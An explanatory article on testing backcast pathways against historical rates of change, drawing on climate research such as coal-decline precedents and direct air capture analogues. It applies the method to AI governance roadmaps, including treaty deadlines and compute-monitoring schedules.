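# Testing backcast pathways against historical rates of institutional and technological change

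## What it means to test a plan against past rates of change

Backcasting is a way of planning that starts from a desired future and works back to the present to find what would have to happen, and by when, to reach that future. The resulting sequence of steps is called a backcast pathway. Forecasting, by contrast, estimates what is likely to happen. John Robinson, a Canadian energy policy researcher, coined the word "backcasting" in 1982, and planners have since applied the method to water supply, cities and new technology.

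Climate researchers have produced many backcast pathways. They set a limit on global warming and compute how quickly the world must phase out coal and expand wind and solar power. Roadmaps for governing AI can take the same form. Someone who wants a working international inspectorate by 2035 might conclude that governments must sign a treaty by 2030, and so must open negotiations next year.

The steps of a well-reasoned pathway lead to the goal, but people may not be able to take them in time. A precedent check is one way to find out whether they can. It compares the speed or scale of change that a pathway requires with what has happened in similar past cases. If a plan needs a country to replace a third of its electricity supply in ten years, the checker looks up how fast countries have replaced their electricity supply before. The technique developed in climate research, which has many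 pathways to test and long runs of data to test them against.

### Why a consistent plan can still fail

Researchers usually build global climate pathways with integrated assessment models, which are computer models that join the energy system, the economy and the climate. A model run succeeds when the modeller's assumptions fit together, so that supply meets demand and emissions stay under the limit. Some ideas fail this test. Jewell and Cherp (2023) point out in *The feasibility of climate action* that when no model can find a route to an outcome, no route is known, but that a route found by a model may still be impossible in practice, because the models mostly leave out factors such as public acceptance, resistance from established industries and governments' other priorities.

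One example is a scenario that Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published in 2018, which assumed that the most efficient ways of using energy would spread rapidly around the world. They found that warming could then be held to 1.5°C with planting forests as the only means of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics replied that the model left out the obstacles to such a rapid spread and the rebound effect, in which people who save energy use some of the saving on more energy. Both objections concern whether the scenario's starting assumptions are realistic, which can't be settled by checking that the assumptions are consistent with each other.

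### Possible, plausible, feasible, probable

People often use these four words as synonyms. Jewell and Cherp distinguish them with the example of a woman called Anna, who may or may not cross a lake.

It is *plausible* that Anna crosses if she gets a boat and learns to sail. The story is consistent and relies only on things that already exist, but there is no evidence yet that she will get the boat. It is *feasible* for her to cross if she has a boat and is learning to sail, because there is now evidence for the assumptions. Jewell and Cherp's short definition of feasible is therefore "do-able under realistic assumptions". It is *probable* that she crosses soon if she has the boat, can sail it, and needs something from the other shore. *Possible* is the broadest of the four terms and includes futures that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. The Anna example has no statement for it, but she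 might cross by some means that nobody has invented.

Probable futures are a subset of feasible ones, which are a subset of plausible ones, which are a subset of possible ones. Jewell and Cherp draw the edges of the probable and feasible regions as blurred. Some other climate researchers instead equate "feasible" with "possible", and call a future "plausible" only when recent trends point towards it.

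The gap between feasible and probable matters most for a backcast pathway. Much of it comes down to what Anna wants. She may be perfectly able to cross and have no reason to. A government may likewise be able to close its coal plants and be unlikely to do it, and a plan that urges it to do so is no worse for the fact that forecasters expect otherwise. Changing the forecast is the purpose of the plan. (This also makes historical speeds awkward evidence, since they record what people did and not everything they could have done.)

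Feasibility also depends on who would have to act. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if some person or group could bring it about in the circumstances they face. On their account, we should ask of any proposal what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. A carbon tax is easier to impose in Sweden than in Indonesia. Sweden's electricity is already low in carbon and its households spend a smaller share of their income on energy, while Indonesia relies heavily on coal and its poor people spend much more of their income on energy.

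To judge for whom a plan is feasible, an assessor must choose whose behaviour to treat as fixed. In 2014 the energy policy researcher Jesse Jenkins estimated that the highest carbon price American businesses and households would tolerate was about a hundredth of the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. He concluded that pricing carbon at the economically ideal level was politically infeasible and that the country needed other policies too. Jenkins treated consumers' resistance as fixed and lawmakers' decisions as free because he was advising lawmakers. Jewell and Cherp think this is the right approach. Treating the audience's own decisions as fixed would only tell them what they were already going to do, and treating everybody's decisions as free would make almost anything count as feasible.

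Few political constraints are absolute. A law of physics can rule an option out, but poverty or weak institutions only make it less likely. Jewell and Cherp use nuclear power as an example in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*. Most countries that introduced it had a stable government and an economy of more than 50 billion dollars. Pakistan, which wanted to match India's nuclear weapons programme, built a plant with an economy of 13 billion dollars, not long after a violent change of regime. Jewell and Cherp regard such cases as rare, and they warn against assuming that an outcome is feasible because it is desirable. But the Pakistani case does mean that a political step described as "infeasible" is nearly always unlikely rather than impossible.

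### The inside view and the outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the project would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from a comparable stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He thought Kahneman's team was, if anything, slightly below average. Nobody disputed this, but the team dropped the subject and carried on, finishing about eight years later.

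Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the episode in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to distinguish two ways of judging a plan. A planner who takes the inside view considers the plan's particular steps, the obstacles to them, and how skill and commitment might overcome those obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view ignores these details and looks at how a class of similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people lean strongly towards the inside view because they see their own problem as unique, and that this produces over-optimistic forecasts. The expert in the episode knew the statistics when he wrote down his own estimate, but he didn't use them until someone asked.

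The story doesn't prove much by itself, and Kahneman agreed. In a later account in *McKinsey Quarterly*, he called the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke" that should not count as evidence for the method. He claimed only that an outside view based on well-chosen similar cases gives a rough idea of how large the answer should be, and may show that the inside estimate is far off.

Adding detail to a doubtful plan can backfire, because every detail is one more thing that has to go right. If a pathway has ten steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of happening on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Yet detail tends to make a story more convincing. In July 1982, Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the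 Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since it includes the suspension, but the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more likely.

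Jewell and Cherp apply this to climate pathways. Modellers have responded to criticism that their pathways are unrealistic by adding social and political barriers to their models. Jewell and Cherp's argument suggests that the added detail may increase people's confidence in a pathway more than it improves the pathway's realism. The experiments tested one-sentence scenarios, not large models, so this goes beyond their findings, but the worry seems reasonable. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns in its backcasting guide that users can fall into optimism bias even when working backwards.

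Detail is still useful because it provides the dated steps to compare with past rates. The outside view also has a weakness because past rates do not explain why change was fast or slow. France, Japan and Sweden cut their use of coal and oil for electricity quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, and the oil crises, state-owned utilities and the scalability of nuclear power may all have helped. A planner who wants to achieve similar speeds needs to know which of these factors mattered most, and the rates alone do not show that.

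### From constraints to a feasibility space

The method has several roots, one of them in political science. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) complained that people used the term "political feasibility" too vaguely for it to be useful in analysis, and often confused it with political cost or good timing. He proposed that a policy is feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, and that anyone who calls it politically infeasible should be ready to name the constraint it breaks. He sorted the political constraints into limits on political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and limits imposed by existing institutions. This makes claims of infeasibility open to argument, but it provides no measure of how fast a change can feasibly happen.

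That question came to the fore in 2008 with Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*. They looked at the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used to show what would happen without any climate policy. Such scenarios rest on a simple product:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

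The last two terms are energy intensity and carbon intensity, and technology can lower both. Pielke and his co-authors asked how much of that reduction the scenario builders had assumed would happen without policy. They calculated what emissions would be if technology stayed at its 1990 level. From that baseline, holding carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million in the median scenario required cutting 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon over the century. The scenario already included 77% of that cut without any policy. Across the scenarios, the share ranged from 57% to 96%.

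Then they compared the assumed rates with observed ones. Every scenario assumed that energy intensity would fall between 2000 and 2010, and most assumed that carbon intensity would too, but the data showed both rising from 2000 to 2005. Most of the scenarios also had energy intensity falling by more than 1% a year. Even a 1% annual decline, sustained for a century, would cut the energy used per unit of output by almost two-thirds, which the three doubted was achievable. Five years is a short record, and a scenario's century-long average could still be met after a bad start. Still, the comparison showed that the rate of change a scenario requires can be checked against data. Other researchers later did this for the growth of particular energy technologies, and disagreed about whether the required rates were out of line with history.

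In an article that went online in October 2019 and that they date to 2020, Jewell and Cherp proposed charting climate actions by what each would cost the people carrying it out and how able those people were to bear the cost. Past behaviour would then show the limit of what was feasible. They drew on their study of countries that had pledged to give up coal power. These countries mostly had plants more than 35 years old, got less than a fifth of their electricity from coal, and had high incomes and relatively transparent governments. China was far from this group, with plants that were on average 12 years old and supplied about 70% of its electricity. Germany, which had a lot of coal and a sizeable mining industry, agreed to phase out coal only by committing more than 40 billion euros to the affected communities. The limit can also shift as costs fall or governments become more capable.

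The 2020 proposal left most of the practical details open. Jewell and Cherp filled them in three years later with a procedure in five steps:

1. Define the target case, which is the step of the pathway under test, with its scale, its place and its deadline (pathways often leave some of these vague).
2. Find reference cases, meaning past episodes similar enough to the target case to compare with it.
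3. Measure how far and how fast the reference cases went, allowing for differences in the size of countries or systems and for the uneven way in which new technologies grow.
4. Build the feasibility space, a chart that places the reference cases by speed or scale and by the circumstances that mattered, with a feasibility frontier at the blurred edge beyond which there are few cases or none.
5. Place the target case on the chart, and adjust the reading for whatever sets it apart from the reference cases.

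The last step is to return to the inside view, which takes some discipline because a determined planner can always find something special about the plan. Jewell and Cherp give an example from a study of wind and solar power that they carried out with colleagues. The study's reference cases were mostly rich countries that had pioneered these technologies, while the climate scenarios placed most of the future growth in emerging economies. Latecomers might grow faster because they can learn from the pioneers, so the team checked whether countries that had started later had in fact reached higher growth rates. The check strengthened the evidence from the reference cases, though Jewell and Cherp allow that later studies may find another mechanism that would speed the growth of renewables.

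## Listing what a pathway requires and by when

Each step in a pathway has a different history, so a checker first has to break the pathway into claims narrow enough to look up. Jewell and Cherp do this for the goal of keeping warming below 1.5°C. In most scenarios that reach the goal, the world gives up coal power and gets more than 60% of its electricity from renewables by 2050. Both claims specify an amount and a date, so a checker can compare them with how quickly countries have closed coal plants or built wind farms.

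For each step, the checker writes down what changes, by how much, where, by when, who has to act, and which other steps have to finish first. Roadmaps rarely supply all six. For example, a roadmap might say that "an international inspectorate checks the world's large data centres by 2035". Checking could mean one visit a year or permanent staff on site. "The world's" could mean every country or only the handful that own such data centres. The deadline might apply to the first inspection or to complete coverage, which could be years apart. Each reading gives a different target case, so the checker has to state which one they are testing, or test several.

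The entry for earlier steps is easy to skip, but skipping it can change the answer a lot. Inspectors cannot enter a country until it has accepted the treaty that lets them in. If a plan that starts in 2026 has a treaty in force by 2030 and a working inspectorate by 2035, the inspectorate has five years, not nine. Other work can overlap, such as developing instruments for the inspectors while diplomats negotiate, and adds no time unless it takes longer than everything else. So the checker needs to find the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

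### The growth rate that a deadline implies

Some steps involve a quantity that has to grow, such as wind turbines, trained inspectors or monitored chips. For these, the checker can work out the required compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage growth that leads from the starting amount to the final one:

required rate = (final amount ÷ initial amount)^(1/years) − 1

Suppose an inspectorate has 100 inspectors and needs 800 by the end of 2035. If it starts recruiting at the end of 2026, it has nine years and must grow by about 26% a year, since 8^(1/9) is about 1.26. If it starts at the end of 2029, it must grow by about 41% a year, and if it starts at the end of 2032, it must double every year. The first three-year delay adds 15 percentage points to the required rate and the second adds 59.

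The result also depends heavily on the starting amount. An inspectorate that begins with 10 people instead of 100 has to grow by 63% a year over the same nine years. Small things often grow at high percentage rates, so the checker should compare the required rate with past cases that started at a similar size. The rate is an average, so an organisation that grows slowly at first, as many do, will have to exceed it later.

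The formula doesn't work for a treaty or agency that does not exist yet, because it would have to divide by an initial amount of zero. For such steps, the useful measure is the time between two defined events, such as the opening of talks and the day the treaty enters into force. The formula is also uninformative for complete phase-outs, because a final amount of zero gives −100% whether the phase-out takes five years or fifty. It makes more sense to count the percentage points that the old technology loses each year. For example, a country that replaces a third of its electricity supply in ten years moves at about 3.3 points a year.

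### Whose choices count as free

The list also has to name who must act, because this affects the verdict. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith ask "feasible for whom?", and Jewell and Cherp's practical answer is to treat the choices of the people the assessment is meant to advise as free and everyone else's as constraints. They find this pattern in a 2021 comparison of 86 policies against deforestation by Bager and colleagues. The comparison assumed that European Union policymakers, who were its audience, could adopt any of the policies, but that bureaucrats, who were not, would fail to carry out the overly complicated ones.

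A constraint therefore always applies to a particular actor. In Jewell and Cherp's example, an investor in renewable energy has to worry about profit, while a politician who wants to ban coal power has to worry about voters losing their jobs. Different groups may also be able to do the same thing. Farmers' cooperatives and local manufacturers were prominent in the early growth of wind power in Germany and Denmark, while in the United Kingdom electric utilities built most of it with largely imported equipment. Bangladesh, Belarus and Turkey have relied on Russian state finance and a Russian supplier for their first nuclear plants. Looking only for capable actors inside the country would miss cases like these.

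Several AI roadmaps include a step in which the United States and China agree to stop the largest AI training runs. An adviser to both governments can treat the signatures as free choices and test only whether officials could carry out the agreement in time, for instance by finding all the computer chips it covers. For an adviser to the Canadian government, both signatures are constraints, so that adviser needs to know how long rival powers have taken to reach agreements of this kind and what a third country can do to speed them up. The same pathway could pass for the first adviser and fail for the second. Even an American president is somewhere in between, since a treaty also needs the consent of the Senate and the Chinese government.

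### What three AI roadmaps require

*A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately introduce laws, policies and new institutions to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) for 20 years. In Phase 1, international institutions would keep these controls from collapsing under rivalry between countries. In Phase 2, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design.

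"Immediately" has to be converted into dates before anyone can compare it with the past. The start is now, and the deadline has to come from an estimate of when superintelligence might otherwise arrive. The deadlines for the later phases depend on Phase 0. If its measures take hold in 2028 and last for the 20 years, researchers have until 2048, far longer than legislators have.

The second roadmap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as an example of such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run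 using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body with seven divisions would run the inspections. Each country would also create or empower an agency to police banned research.

Most of the draft's dates count from the day the treaty enters into force, and the draft doesn't fix that day. Within 120 days, each country must locate every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it into a monitored site and submit a register, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

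An appendix to the same draft has a slower schedule. It puts clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and allows two years for the rest. For the smallest clusters the two schedules differ by a factor of six, and a checker has to test both. The slower one looks more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find. The timing also depends on whether the target is most of the chips or all of the clusters. A few very large facilities hold most of the chips, so governments could register most chips within days and still be looking for most clusters a year later.

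Day 1 is also misleading because Scher and colleagues assume that governments are already tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s, preparing buildings for relocated chips and training staff before the treaty takes effect. Comparisons of this step with past inspection systems should measure time from when those preparations begin.

The commentary implies two more deadlines. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up with them, probably in a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join, or face enforcement, within about two years of a deal, although no article of the treaty sets that limit. According to the commentary, delay also adds to the work, because the computing needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling threefold each year, and the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at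 the same pace. After a two-year delay, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 1.8 (16 ÷ 9) to give the same protection. The treaty's research ban is meant to stop this trend, but it can't do so until the treaty is in force.

The treaty also depends on research. Monitoring devices built into the chips would let inspectors check them from a distance. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that could withstand a capable state, and think fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two. The halt does not have to wait for this, since inspectors would work on site in the meantime and switch off any chips they could not verify. Scher and colleagues set no date for the research on aligning superintelligence with human interests, and say the halt could last for decades.

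The third roadmap is *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but a 2029 deal between the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes the scenario as a year-by-year account from 2027 to 2040. In their notes to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing, with no global regulator. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars.

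Those numbers are encouraging but leave out the earlier steps. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not yet exist. Work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and other tasks either has not started or is not on track. Each needs its own line in the list, with a start date and a duration.

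Some steps start when an event occurs rather than on a set date, so dating them requires a forecast. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the pause in AI development should by default start when AIs become capable enough to take over the safety work, provided they are also aligned.

| | *A Narrow Path* | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 20-year block on superintelligence, starting immediately; international system in Phase 1 | US–China coalition, open to all countries; no date for entry into force | US–China deal in 2029; later, countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |
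| Agencies | New national institutions immediately; international ones in Phase 1 | Executive Council, Coalition Technical Body and a research agency in each country | National regulators; no global one |
| Verification | International oversight system in Phase 1 | All clusters above 16 H100s within 120 days of entry into force (two years in the appendix) | About 99% of AI computing power in declared sites |
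| Research | Measurement of intelligence and safe-by-design AI, within the 20 years | On-chip monitoring in two to five years; alignment, possibly decades | Alignment, by 2040 |

All three groups write for governments and treat the decision to act as one that governments can simply make. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. The AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In a comment on the announcement, a reader objected that the scenario seems to require political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that politicians do not think that way. The reader also found it odd that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario.

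This objection matters little to an official deciding whether to pursue the deal, because the official can choose to do so, but it is central for a donor deciding whether to fund a campaign for the deal. The safest course is to run the check twice, once treating the decision to sign as a free choice and once treating it as a step that takes time.

### Deadlines from AI forecasts

Where a roadmap gives no date, the checker can derive one from the event that the plan has to precede. In the MIRI draft, that event is fairly clearly the arrival of AI that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before then because such systems might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

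The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite experts with later median dates for automated AI research, ranging from 2028 to 2033. Those estimates date from April 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its own dates much earlier, so 2033 is now a late estimate. It is still useful as a second deadline, to show how much of the verdict depends on the forecast.

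| | AI researchers replaced by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest entry into force, if registering the chips takes 120 days | Early September 2027 | Early September 2033 |
| Latest entry into force, if it takes two years | End of 2025 | End of 2031 |
| Yearly growth for an inspectorate to go from 100 to 800 people, starting at the end of 2026 | 700% | 35% |

Counting from December 2026, the faster forecast leaves nine months to negotiate the treaty and bring it into force, and the slower one leaves almost seven years. If the smallest clusters take two years to find, the latest starting date has already passed under the faster forecast. The governments could still be monitoring most of the chips by the end of 2027, but not all of them. The treaty is the same in both columns, so a checker who reports a verdict for only one of them is mostly reporting a view about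 AI timelines.

A planner who uses a forecast's median as the deadline accepts an even chance of being late. The November update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so a plan that takes effect on the last day of 2027 has roughly even odds of starting after AI has reached that level. A cautious planner would aim for an earlier date, which would raise the required speeds again.

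The plan itself can also move the deadline. The update's forecast holds only if nobody slows AI development, and these roadmaps aim to slow it. So only the first steps have to be finished before the forecast date. After that, the time available depends on how long the slowdown lasts, which is why *A Narrow Path* can give its researchers 20 years.

The dates in a roadmap can also become outdated quickly. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, set a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would arrive by default. Under the group's forecast four months later, a 2029 deal would probably come after AI had replaced the best researchers. The scenario would now need either a deal by 2027 or an earlier, smaller slowdown that kept a 2029 deal viable.

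## Choosing the historical cases to compare with

After writing down the target case, the checker needs past episodes to compare it with. Choosing them takes more judgement than any other part of a precedent check, and two careful people can choose different cases and reach opposite verdicts.

### Tests of similarity

Jewell and Cherp choose reference cases by the kind of process involved. Replacing coal plants with wind farms is a technological transition, so the obvious reference cases are earlier technological transitions. Eating less meat is a change of habit, so the decline of smoking is a better guide to it than the history of power stations. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* compares capturing and burying carbon dioxide with nuclear, wind and solar power, which also grew because of government policy. This test rules out some tempting comparisons for AI roadmaps. Smartphones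 spread very quickly because people wanted to buy them, so their growth is a poor guide to how soon governments will let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Circumstances also matter, but only if there is reason to think they affect the speed of change. Jewell and Cherp's list includes the size of the system, its wealth, its political institutions and the maturity of the technology. For some questions the stage of economic development also matters. Energy use rises strongly as countries develop, so anyone testing a scenario in which poor countries grow richer on very little energy should look at how much energy other countries used at the same stage.

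Every extra selection criterion shrinks the sample. Accepting only rich democracies with large mining industries and more than 50 million people may leave two or three countries. With so few, nobody can tell whether a rate of change was typical or partly due to luck or an unrecorded cause. Looser criteria bring in more cases but make it harder to explain why those cases are relevant. Jewell and Cherp say there is no "fail-safe algorithm" for striking the balance.

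Researchers differ widely in how closely their historical cases resemble the technology they are testing. Van Ewijk and McDowall compared carbon capture with one similar technology, the equipment that removes sulphur from power station exhaust. Odenweller and colleagues tested the European Union's hydrogen targets against a range of cases that included nuclear weapons and high-speed railways.

A few cases can still be useful if the checker examines each one closely. Jewell and Cherp did this for a plan to replace coal with wind and solar power in Australia's main electricity market. The planned fall in coal up to 2029 resembles Britain's between 1988 and 1998. From 2029 to 2040 it resembles Britain's between 2007 and 2017, and also the fall in oil use at French power stations after 1974. The speeds therefore have precedents, but the circumstances differ. British coal use levelled off for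 years between its two declines, and the later decline came while electricity demand was shrinking. France replaced its oil mainly with nuclear power. The Australian plan does not include a pause, a fall in demand or nuclear plants.

### From 147 declines to 43

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, examined whether fossil fuels had ever declined as fast as they must to keep warming to 1.5°C. They used electricity data from 1960 to 2018 for the world, five world regions and the 105 countries with a supply of more than 10 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). In smaller countries, the closure of a single power station can look like a national transition.

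They measured each ten-year decline as a share of the country's total electricity supply. If a fuel provides 5% of a country's electricity and its output halves, the decline is 2.5%, not 50%. They excluded declines of 5% or less because these did not seem to signal a real change in technology or policy. That left 147 cases, including some governments' pledges to close their coal plants.

Ten of the 11 declines that exceeded 30% were in small countries that generated less than 50 terawatt-hours a year, such as Denmark. In countries with between 100 and 1,000 terawatt-hours, almost every decline was below 25%. The exception was British coal, which fell by 30% from 2007 to 2017. Above 1,000 terawatt-hours, declines of more than 10% were rare, although American coal fell by 19% from 2008 to 2018. Coal fell by 11% in the same decade across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The only notable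 worldwide decline was in oil, which fell by 5% between 1977 and 1987.

Vinichenko and colleagues then dropped every country with a system smaller than 100 terawatt-hours, roughly the size of Norway's, because even the smallest region in the climate scenarios is more than 15 times larger. This left 43 cases, of which 37 were national, five regional and one global.

The size cut can determine whether a pathway has historical precedents. In the median scenario from the group that keeps warming closest to 1.5°C, coal in Asia falls by 31% between 2020 and 2030. That speed has precedents if the sample includes Denmark, but almost none if the cut excludes it. The cut therefore needs a good justification, and Vinichenko and colleagues offer one. They argue that a large system has many kinds of power plant, many regions and many political interests, and whatever drives a fuel out rarely affects all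 of them at once.

The pattern could also arise because the sample contains far more small systems than large ones. Small systems would then account for most of the fastest declines even if size made no difference. Vinichenko and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They compared the full distribution of decline rates in larger and smaller systems, and they calculated how likely it was that larger systems would show so few very fast declines if both groups had the same chance of them. They concluded that the size effect was real.

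The oil crises of the 1970s hit all oil-importing countries at once. That is close to the pressure on every country that a supporter of the scenarios could expect from a worldwide climate policy. Even so, oil-fired generation in the OECD fell by only about 10% of total electricity supply in a decade.

Declines caused by economic collapse or war raise a different problem. Fossil fuel use fell fast in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s because the economy was collapsing, and the region's electricity system shrank by more than a quarter in one decade. Nobody proposes to reach a climate target that way. Similarly, the decline of coal in Ukraine from 2008 to 2018 reflected the armed conflict in the Donbas, where most of the country's coal lies. Jewell and Cherp describe such cases as excluded, but they remain among the 43 cases in the 2021 study, where Vinichenko and colleagues marked most of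 them off in a separate part of the chart. Wartime production raises the same problem as a precedent for rapid growth. It seems better to keep and label these cases than to delete them, because readers can then see how they affect the results.

### Demand growth and the feasibility zones

The chart plots the speed of decline against the change in electricity demand over the same ten years. Demand matters because a country whose consumption is growing has to build new plants to meet that growth as well as to replace the coal it gives up.

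Vinichenko and colleagues divided the chart into a grid and scored each square. A case counts towards its own square and every square with a slower decline or weaker demand growth, because they reasoned that an easier task must also be feasible. For example, a decline of 12% while demand grew by 17% also counts as evidence that a decline of 6% with flat demand is feasible. Larger systems count for more, with a weight of 1 at 100 terawatt-hours, 2 at 1,000 and 3 at 10,000. Zone A contains the squares that score above 10, zone B those with lower scores above zero, and zone C those that score zero. Zone D holds the post-Soviet cases.

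The right-hand column of the same chart plots coal in Asia between 2020 and 2030 for the 35 climate scenarios with little or no overshoot, meaning that warming barely exceeds 1.5°C, if at all.

| Zone | Past cases in larger systems | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many, in systems of all sizes and with all kinds of replacement | 6 |
| B | Few, all in countries under 600 terawatt-hours; another fossil fuel or nuclear power did the replacing, except for British coal in 2007–2017 | 6 |
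| C | None | 23 |
| D | Only former Soviet countries in economic collapse | 0 |

The six scenarios in zone A look less feasible on inspection, because they assume a worldwide carbon tax from 2020 that was never introduced, and they move into zone B in the following decade. Another 34 scenarios let warming overshoot further and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air later. Ten of these land in zone C in at least one decade. In total, 33 of the 69 scenarios have coal in Asia declining at a pace that no larger system has matched under similar growth in demand. All but one of the rest have only rare precedents.

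The closest precedent of similar size is the decline of coal in the OECD from 2008 to 2018, which was about a third as fast as the median decline for Asia in the low-overshoot scenarios. Demand in the OECD grew by 1% over that decade, compared with a median of 27% for Asia in the scenarios. The OECD's coal plants were 31 years old on average at the start, compared with 12 in Asia.

This result holds up fairly well when the details change. When Vinichenko and colleagues measured declines over 20 years instead of 10, the gap between history and the scenarios widened, because many past declines came just before or after a period of growth. The border between zones A and B is less firm, because the cut-off score of 10 is a convention. For coal in the OECD, 33 scenarios lie in zone A and 33 in zone B, so a different cut-off could move many of them. The data also end in 2018, so any faster declines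 since then are missing.

### When the choice decides the answer

The conclusion about Asian coal holds under several reasonable choices of historical cases. Choosing cases is much harder for direct air capture, which uses chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air, which operators can then store underground. Plants worldwide captured only about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, so the technology has almost no growth record of its own, and forecasters have to rely on the records of other technologies.

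Edwards, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, combined the growth records of older technologies with early signs of adoption, such as companies' announced plans, and used the results in a model of the energy system and the climate. Direct air capture could remove up to 4.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by mid-century if it grows like solar power, but 0.2 billion if it grows like natural gas pipelines. According to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research shows how important a new climate technology could be*, these are yearly amounts, and the researchers chose technologies with "strategic similarities" to direct air capture from a database of hundreds. Global emissions are over 40 billion tonnes a year, so the choice of comparison determines whether direct air capture looks like a major or a minor part of climate policy. With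 slow growth, the world also has to generate 44% less electricity from fossil fuels without carbon capture in 2050 than with fast growth.

In 2026, Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues tried again with a different model and three reference technologies in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*. They chose liquefied natural gas as a cautious comparison, and ammonia synthesis because it resembles the kind of direct air capture that uses liquid chemicals at high temperature. They added wind power for the low-temperature kind, which uses solid materials, because factories may be able to mass-produce the capture units. For each technology they ran 1,000 simulations, varying the starting capacity, the growth rate and the eventual demand.

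| Reference technology | Carbon dioxide captured per year by 2050 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Up to 4.9 billion tonnes | Edwards and colleagues |
| Wind power | About 0.25 billion (median) | Zurbriggen and colleagues |
| Natural gas pipelines | 0.2 billion | Edwards and colleagues |
| Ammonia synthesis | About 0.07 billion (median) | Zurbriggen and colleagues |
| Liquefied natural gas | About 0.02 billion (median) | Zurbriggen and colleagues |

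The two models differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Some of the spread also comes from uncertainty about what governments might do. When Zurbriggen and colleagues assumed ten times more capacity in 2030, the result for ammonia-like growth rose about sevenfold. Still, the result for solar power is far from all the others, and whether direct air capture can remove billions of tonnes a year by 2050 depends largely on whether solar power belongs in the comparison.

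Edwards and colleagues seem to have been unsure how well solar power serves as an analogue for direct air capture. The journal version of their abstract presents solar power as a high-growth analogue. Another version, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory posted, describes it as one of the "less similar" analogues, perhaps relevant if the world adopted direct air capture as an emergency measure. That version also reports that direct air capture generally stays below a billion tonnes a year in 2050, and would stay below that level until the end of the century if it grew as railways or gas pipelines did. A policymaker would form quite different expectations from the two abstracts, although they describe the same research.

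### Three errors to look for

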